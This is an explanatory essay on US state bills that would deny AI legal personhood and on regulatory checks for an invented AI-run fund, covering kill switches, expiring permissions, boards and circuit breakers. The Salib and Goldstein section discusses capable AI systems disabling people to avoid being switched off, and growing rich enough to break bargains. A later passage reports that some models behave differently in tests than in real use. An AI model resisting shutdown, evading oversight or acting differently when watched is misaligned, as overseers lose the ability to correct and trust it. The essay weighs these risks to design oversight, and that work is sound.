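Several states want to prevent AI from ever becoming a legal person. The table shows the main laws and bills as of early December 2026.

| State | Status | What AI could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Be a legal person |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Be a legal person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Be a legal person |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Be a legal person |
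| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 but stalled in the Senate | Be a legal person |
| Ohio | In committee since October 2025, with no report that it has passed | Be a legal person, own property or manage a company |
| Missouri | Committee hearing in March 2026, with no report that it has passed | Be a legal person, own property or manage a company |
| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | Be a legal person or a shield from criminal liability |

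The sponsors of bills to deny AI legal personhood mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that the makers of self-driving cars should not be able to blame a crash on the AI (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). The House passed his bill 94 to 2, and PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after it reached the Senate's calendar on 21 April. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy records as Public Chapter 781, excludes AI and computer algorithms from the definition of "person" in the state's statutes.

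A state law that denies legal personhood to AI programs has little effect on Bayern's company, because the LLC is the legal person in his plan and the program only directs it.

The Ohio General Assembly's bill *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would bar an AI system from serving as a company's manager or director and from owning any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Assets that an AI system manages would belong to the person responsible for it, and the owner or user would be responsible for any harm the system caused. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reported that the sponsor, Thad Claggett, wants courts to find that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

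The bill would still leave a gap because its definition of an owner includes companies. The "person" responsible for a trading agent could therefore be an LLC with no human member and little money. A victim could hold the people behind that LLC liable if they had deliberately given it too little capital to pay for damage, but if nobody was behind it, there would be no one to hold liable. Ohio might also have trouble applying its rule on managers to a company formed in another state.

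Opponents also have practical objections. Missouri's Chamber of Commerce told senators that unclear definitions in the state's bill would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* argues that Ohio's bill would interfere with contracts that software carries out automatically.

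### The case for letting AI own property

In their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if highly capable future AI systems with their own goals had some legal rights. People might want to switch such a system off before it can do harm. That would give the system a reason to disable them first, which would give people more reason to act early.

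Salib and Goldstein propose letting these systems own property, make contracts and sue over injuries, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the argument works:

| What the two sides do | Result without trade | Result with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3 each | 7 each |
| One attacks | 5 for the attacker, 0 for the other | The same |
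| Both attack | 1 each | The same |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. With trade, peace is worth 7 to each side and a surprise attack only 5, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Legal rights matter because a system that expected people to seize its earnings would have no reason to count on receiving the payoff of 7 from peace.

Trade does not remove all of the danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The argument also assumes that the system wants things it can buy and that people have something to offer it. A system that could do all the work itself might gain little from trade. Salib and Goldstein's supporters can reply that even a system better than people at everything has limited time and computing power, so it may still gain by paying people to do some of the work.

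The best objection from supporters of a ban is that a system with property rights could reinvest its earnings for decades, until its fund grew beyond any person's control. Once it was rich enough, it might no longer need to keep its bargains. Salib and Goldstein ask only for rights in private law, not for votes, and a government could still tax a system that owned property, but the system could use its money to buy political influence without a vote.

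Supporters of a ban also doubt that an AI system with its own money would make victims better off. If a system with $1 million causes $50 million of damage, its victims can recover at most 2% of their losses from it, and whoever set it up may claim that the system alone was responsible. One answer is to let AI own property while keeping its makers and users liable as well, which is consistent with the argument about trade.

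For the trading agents of 2026, the ban's supporters have the better case. These agents pursue goals set by their customers, and there is little evidence that they want money for themselves, so owning property would not obviously make them behave better. But it would make it easier for their users to avoid paying for damage the agents cause. The argument about trade could become more relevant if later systems have lasting goals of their own, but none of the state laws has an expiry date. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them.

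## Which checks would work on an autonomous fund?

A law that denies AI legal personhood may help a court decide who pays for harm an AI agent causes, but it does not prevent the harm. In 2026, regulators proposed several ways to prevent it. Most adapt older controls on banks and brokers, and there is no public evidence that anyone has tested them on a large autonomous fund.

### What officials have proposed

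The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 contains the widest set of proposals. Sheldon Mills, who led it, found British regulation broadly sound but made seven recommendations to the FCA's board, including common standards for identifying AI agents and limiting their authority, a joint plan for AI failures that hit several firms at once, and AI tools that would let the FCA watch the whole market. The review covers retail finance, so its proposals would apply to a customer's trading agent sooner than to a hedge fund's.

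The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, lists 12 practices for financial firms. For agents that carry out transactions, it suggests having one or two people approve anything above a set value, giving each agent its own identifier, recording its transactions and having a way to shut it down. Firms can choose which practices to follow, because the FSB cannot make binding rules.

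The FSB's final report came out on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that firms should now set risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped a line about treating agents as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final report adds that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. An agent may therefore be quite different a few months after a firm approves it.

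In June, Breeden asked whether markets need a guardrail that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule.

### One fund and three failures

These proposals address different dangers, which an invented fund, Alder, can help to separate. Alder has $2 billion of its own money and $4 billion of borrowed money, so it holds $6 billion of shares, a leverage of 3. An AI agent makes every trade through two brokers. A bank lends the money and acts as custodian, keeping the shares and handing them over when Alder sells. Alder belongs to a medical research foundation in a country with no rule on how much foundations must spend.

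Alder could fail in three ways. In the first, a software update hides completed purchases from the agent, so it keeps buying the same share at $50 million a minute, half through each broker. In the second, share prices fall by 10%, and Alder has to sell at the same time as many similar funds. In the third, the founder dies, the foundation's directors leave without being replaced, and the agent goes on reinvesting the profits for a century.

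### Limits on the whole portfolio

Alder's mandate lets it invest no more than 5% of its assets, or $300 million, in one company. If each broker enforces that limit only on the orders it receives, the faulty agent can still buy $600 million of the company's shares in 12 minutes. A single limit on the whole portfolio would stop it after six minutes, at $300 million.

Someone has to see the whole portfolio to enforce such a limit. Many funds already pay an independent administrator to value their holdings, but often only once a day or once a month. To stop a coding error, the administrator would have to check every order before it reached a broker. That would cost money and slightly delay each trade, and Alder could not trade if the administrator's computers failed.

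The limit also has to count a swap that tracks $100 million of shares as $100 million, even if the fund has put up only $7.5 million of collateral. Otherwise a fund could repeat what Archegos did while staying within the limit.

A badly designed limit on leverage can make a crowded sale worse. After a 10% fall, Alder has $5.4 billion of shares and $1.4 billion of its own money, so its leverage has risen to almost 4. If its mandate sets a strict maximum of 3, it must sell $1.2 billion of shares while the market is falling. This protects Alder's lender but pushes the price down further for everyone else who holds the same shares.

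Alder could avoid this by normally keeping its leverage at 2 and treating 3 as the maximum. Share prices would then have to fall by 25% before it had to sell. But if shares return 7% a year and loans cost 5%, Alder would earn 9% a year on its own money instead of 11%. This safety margin would cost it $40 million in a typical year, so a fund that competes for investors may not keep one unless a regulator or lender insists.

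### Stopping one fund

A kill switch at the broker works well against a coding error if someone presses it in time. The person or program that controls it should be outside the fund, since a manager who is losing money has a reason to wait. The FSB's draft describes switches that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual one, in which people take over an agent's work in stages. A gradual shutdown would let Alder keep repaying debts and reducing risk but stop its agent from buying anything.

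Pressing the switch after ten minutes would still leave Alder with $500 million of unwanted shares to manage. Suppose $2 billion of the stock normally trades each day and its price typically moves by 2% a day. By the square-root rule for trading costs, selling everything in one day would cost about $5 million, while spreading the sale over five days would cost about $2.2 million. But while Alder waited, a single day's price move could easily gain or lose it $10 million. Somebody has to decide how quickly to sell, so a fund needs a standby manager with the authority and information to take over within minutes.

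The custodian is less useful for stopping trades. American share trades settle on the next business day, so by the time the custodian hears that Alder must pay for its purchases, the brokers have already completed them. If the custodian refused to pay, Alder would default. The custodian is better placed to stop money from leaving the fund altogether, for example through a payment to an unknown account.

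Once a blockchain transfer is complete, only whoever controls the receiving wallet can send the coins back, so any check on a crypto fund has to work before the payment. One option is a wallet that needs two keys, one held by the agent and the other by an independent custodian. The custodian's approval would slow every trade, and if the custodian lost its key, the fund could lose access to its money. Issuers of some coins linked to the dollar can freeze them in a wallet, but nobody can do that with Bitcoin.

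A kill switch can also cause harm by stopping an agent that is working properly. An agent buying during a panic may look erratic, and stopping it removes a buyer the market needs. A broker that fears a lawsuit over a late shutdown will tend to use the switch too often.

### Whose agent it is and what it may do

A broker must identify an agent before it can stop that agent or tell others about it. The FCA's Mills Review notes that Britain has no register of companies that operate AI agents. A firm that receives an agent's request often cannot check who sent it or tell a real customer's agent from an impostor. Technology and payment companies are developing their own identity systems, but these do not work with one another.

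Mills would prefer common standards, developed as part of Open Finance, a British plan to let customers share their financial data between firms. He accepts that agents may spread before these standards are ready. A quicker alternative is a separate set of rules that every agent's developer must follow.

A register would show who runs an agent but not what the agent will do, so it would not by itself prevent any of Alder's three failures. Its main value would be to make other checks possible. If 300 funds used a faulty version of the same model, a regulator with a good register could warn them all within minutes. The register could also show how much money depended on that model, if funds reported their size. It would miss foreign funds and private crypto wallets that nobody had registered, and small firms would find it harder than large ones to afford the paperwork.

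The next step is to tie each trade to a permission somebody gave. European trading records already show which algorithm made a decision, but not whether anyone had authorised it to. Under the Mills proposals, a customer would give an agent limited permission, which they could withdraw at any time, and the firm receiving the agent's order could check at once that the permission was still valid. Alder's permission might be to "buy and sell listed shares, up to 5% in any company, until 31 December". Every order would refer to the permission, and brokers would reject any order outside it.

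The expiry date may be the most useful part, although neither Mills nor the FSB discusses funds that run for a century. If the agent's permission lapsed each year unless a person renewed it, the agent would have to stop in the first year with no directors, which would deal directly with Alder's third failure. An annual expiry would cost almost nothing. It could fail if renewal became a formality, or if the permission lapsed during a crisis, when Alder most needed to trade. A few weeks' notice to the custodian and a standby manager would reduce the second problem.

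Records on their own can only explain a failure after it has happened. The FSB's draft suggests saving an agent's reasoning at each decision, and the data and tools it used. These records would help investigators find Alder's coding error, because they would show the agent looking for purchases that had already gone through.

### People who can dismiss the agent

Human approval is the oldest check and the easiest to turn into a formality. If Alder's agent makes 2,000 trades a day, a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 33 hours to review them. Spending ten minutes on each of the 20 largest would take a manageable three hours or so, but the coding error could cause damage through orders too small to be among those 20.

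Under the FSB's draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, the authority and an incentive to step in. The FSB suggests checking whether any reviewers approve everything an agent recommends, and having each system monitored by staff who did not design it. Approval rates are a crude measure, though, because a reviewer should approve nearly everything from an agent that is nearly always right.

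An independent board would set the mandate, read the results and replace the agent if necessary, but it would not review trades. American mutual funds have a similar arrangement. After the first two years, the fund's board or investors must renew the manager's contract every year, and they can end it at any time on no more than 60 days' notice. Directors rarely end the contract, partly because investors usually chose the fund for its manager.

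An AI agent should be easier to replace than a star manager. It has no contract to pay off and no loyal clients, and a new one could start the same day. But the board cannot rely on the threat of dismissal to improve the agent's behaviour, and a replacement built on the same model may have the same fault.

The board needs to exist before the agent starts trading. In examples published on 19 October, the FCA described firms that deployed AI before deciding who was responsible for it. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

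A board of five directors paid $100,000 each would cost Alder only 0.025% of its own money a year. Keeping the seats filled for a century is harder. If the directors choose their own successors, they may become too comfortable with the agent, and if they all leave, nobody can appoint new ones. An outside body such as a court or a charity regulator therefore needs the authority to fill empty seats, and someone has to tell it when they are empty. The custodian could do this, since it would notice that nobody had signed the yearly permission.

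### Money to pay for harm

Insurance could pay the people harmed by Alder's coding error, though it would not stop the error itself. It would also give the insurer a reason to inspect the fund's controls and charge more if they are weak. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, the annual premium would be at least $1 million. A fund with a good portfolio limit should pay less.

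Insurance works much better for separate accidents than for shared ones. An insurer that covers 100 autonomous funds collects at least $100 million a year in premiums and expects about one claim a year. If all the funds use the same model and the fault is in the model, the insurer expects the same number of claims on average, but they would all come in the same year and total $10 billion, or 100 years of premiums. An insurer would probably refuse to cover that risk or set a low limit on what it would pay.

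The alternative is to make each fund set aside capital. Alder could keep $100 million in cash or short-term government bonds that its agent could not touch. A reserve held in shares would shrink in the same crash that caused the damage. A fixed reserve is also too small for a large accident and wasteful for a careful fund. Even a generous reserve would be little use after many funds sold the same assets at once, because a court could not easily determine how much of the fall in prices was Alder's fault.

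### Learning from accidents that almost happened

If the portfolio limit stops Alder's agent after six minutes, the fund may lose very little, but other funds that installed the same update would still want to know what happened. Aviation handles such cases through confidential reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of near misses from American pilots and other aviation workers, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly.

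A similar system could collect reports of AI near misses in finance. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and the risk of overwhelming regulators with trivial reports. Firms may also stay silent if they fear being fined for what they report. Customers have no duty to report that an AI agent nearly emptied their brokerage account, so brokers would have to report it.

Some failures are too small for any one firm to notice, although the total harm may be large. The FCA's Mills Review gives the example of an update to a widely used model that slightly changes its behaviour at many firms. Mills wants the FCA to use AI to look for such patterns across firms in near real time, while people decide whether to intervene. He also suggests that British authorities agree in advance who would do what in an AI failure affecting many firms, and rehearse the response with other countries. The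 FCA's tools would be limited by the data that firms send, and regulators still lack complete data on foreign hedge funds.

### Rehearsing a crowded sale

A stress test on Alder alone might show whether it could survive a 30% fall in share prices, but not whether Alder and its rivals would together turn a 10% fall into a 30% one. To find that out, regulators have to test many firms at once.

In an exercise completed in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses how they would react to a sudden market shock. It then told them how their combined reactions would affect the market and asked again. Some funds turned out to be counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. Breeden argued that AI makes such exercises more important and should change how regulators run them.

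A regulator could in principle test AI agents directly instead of asking managers what they would do. It could run thousands of versions of a crisis overnight. But firms might be reluctant to hand over agents that contain valuable strategies, and the results would go out of date whenever a firm changed its model. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, so calm behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it would be for a conventional program.

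A test also has no effect unless someone acts on it. If the exercise showed that Alder and its rivals would all sell the same shares, regulators could ask lenders to demand more collateral beforehand. Lenders could also sign a standstill agreement in advance, promising to leave their money with a borrower for a time. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, unpaid promises that imitated such agreements prevented the most loan defaults. Archegos's banks discussed a similar arrangement only after the firm had run out of money. Regulators would have to supervise any such agreement, because lenders allowed to coordinate in a crisis might be tempted to coordinate on what they charge.

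### Stopping the whole market

Existing circuit breakers respond to price moves, but the market-wide stop that Breeden raised would respond to faulty AI models, which are much harder to recognise. If hundreds of agents sell within a minute, a regulator would have little time to find out whether they share a fault or are reacting correctly to the same terrible news.

Such a stop could take at least two forms. It could close the whole market, which is simple but prevents people from selling for ordinary reasons, such as to pay a bill. Or it could apply only to AI agents, which would require exchanges to recognise their orders and would remove agents that were buying as well as those that were selling. In either case the debts remain, so Alder's lender could still demand more collateral during the pause, when Alder could not sell shares to provide it.

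A pause can still help if it gives buyers time to raise money, as the five-second pause in the Flash Crash may have done. But investors may behave differently when they know a stop is coming, and the clearest example is China in January 2016.

### China's circuit breaker

After Chinese share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, regulators created a circuit breaker to calm future falls. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market would close for the day.

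The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016. The index fell by 7% that day and the market closed early. On Thursday it happened again, after 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). After the 15-minute pause, the index took only a minute or two to fall from the first limit to the second.

That evening the Chinese securities regulator suspended the circuit breaker. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reported that the regulator admitted the rule had amplified volatility instead of calming the market. *Less-than-stellar start for China’s stock markets in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2016) quoted a statement in which the regulator said the rule was currently doing more harm than good.

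The likely reason is that the rule rewarded people who sold first. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes the choice from a trader's point of view. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares. A 7% fall would also close the market and leave anyone who had waited holding their shares overnight. So it made sense to sell as soon as the index began to fall, and each sale brought the limit closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The Conversation's *China’s stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* (2016) pointed out the same incentive at the time.

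The two limits were also too close together. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further fall of two percentage points ended the day's trading. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* (2016) noted that the American limits leave 13 percentage points between the first pause and the end of the day's trading, so an American investor who sees the first pause has much less reason to expect the market to close that day.

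The circuit breaker probably does not explain the whole fall. Shanghai's main index had lost 12% since the start of the year by 7 January and almost 23% by the end of the month, so nearly half of the fall came after the regulator had suspended the rule. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a slowing economy and the end of the ban on share sales by large shareholders.

*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus among earlier studies of price limits. A study of Korean shares had found a magnet effect, while one of American bond futures had found that prices tended to turn back before reaching the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) concluded that China's older limits on individual shares calmed trading, especially when prices were falling. One possible explanation is that an investor who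 cannot sell one share can still raise cash by selling another, but not when the whole market closes.

Strict circuit breakers did not prevent large losses in the crash of October 1987 either. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had them and suffered some of the largest losses. Three countries are weak evidence, but a crash that develops over several days will outlast a pause of a few minutes or hours.

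AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. An agent can read an exchange's rules and work out that it should sell before a halt, and thousands of others could do the same at the same moment. A market-wide stop for AI failures should therefore have widely spaced limits and avoid closing the market for a whole day. Regulators could first test different limits on simulated agents, which China's regulators could not easily have done in 2015.

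### Payouts and end dates

None of the stops above would affect the last of Alder's failures, because a fund that grows steadily for a century never does anything alarming on any single day. If its $2 billion of capital grew by 7% a year, it would have $59 billion after 50 years and about $1.7 trillion after 100. A rule requiring it to pay out 5% of its capital at the end of each year would reduce those sums to $4.5 billion and $10 billion. Probably no fund could earn 7% for so long, but the payout would slow its growth at any rate of return.

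The payout needed to stop a fund from gaining on other investors depends on how much faster it grows. If the fund earns r a year, pays out a share p of its capital and other wealth grows by g a year, its share of all wealth stays constant when:

(1 + r)(1 − p) = 1 + g

If Alder earns 7% and other wealth grows by 4%, a payout of 2.8% is enough to keep Alder's share of total wealth from growing. If Alder earned 20%, it would have to pay out 13.3%. A fixed rate of 5% would therefore be stricter than necessary for a fund with ordinary returns and too lenient for one with exceptional returns. A rate that rose with the fund's size or returns would work better, though the rule would be harder to draft and easier to dispute.

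A tax authority or charity regulator could enforce the rule from yearly accounts. The rule would have to specify who may receive the money, because a payment to a sister foundation run by the same agent leaves that agent controlling just as much capital. The rule would hinder purposes that require long-term saving, such as preparing for a rare disaster.

A fixed end date is simpler. Private equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually last about ten years and then return the money to investors. The Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest charities, plans to spend all its money and close by the end of 2045. If Alder had to close after 50 years, it could never reach $1.7 trillion. But other traders would know when it had to sell, so a single closing date could cause the crowded sale that other checks are meant to prevent. Selling over five or ten years would reduce that risk.

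### Which checks catch which failure

The table assumes that each check works as intended and that Alder trades shares through ordinary brokers.

| Check | Coding error | Crowded sale | A century of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the whole portfolio | Stops it within minutes | Helps if the fund keeps slack | No effect |
| Kill switch | Stops trading but leaves the shares | Little use, and may remove a buyer | Works only if someone presses it |
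| Register of agents | Helps warn other funds | Shows how many funds share a model | Could show that nobody is in charge |
| Permission that expires | No effect unless the order breaks its limits | No effect | Stops the agent |
| Independent board | Too slow | Can lower leverage beforehand | Can change the goal or the agent |
| Insurance or reserve | Pays for some of the damage | Unlikely to cover it | No effect |
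| Near-miss reports | Help prevent a repeat | Could reveal a shared fault | No effect |
| Stress test across firms | No effect | Can reveal the danger beforehand | No effect |
| Market-wide stop | Works only if the whole market falls | May help or make it worse | No effect |
| Payout rule or end date | No effect | No effect, or worse near the end date | Limits the growth |

Alder could protect itself fairly cheaply against the coding error and the century of growth. A portfolio limit and a standby manager would deal with most of the danger from the coding error. Permission that must be renewed each year, and a board whose vacancies someone else can fill, would deal with most of the danger from the century of growth. A crowded sale is harder to guard against, because Alder can reduce its own borrowing but not its rivals'. If only Alder borrows less, it earns less every year and still loses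 money when the others sell.

A crypto fund would be harder to control. If Alder's agent held the only key to the fund's wallets, no broker could reject its orders and no custodian could hold back a payment. A board could vote to dismiss the agent but could not take the money from it. The founder would have to build the second key, the expiry date and the payout into the wallets before handing them over, because nobody could add them afterwards without the agent's cooperation.
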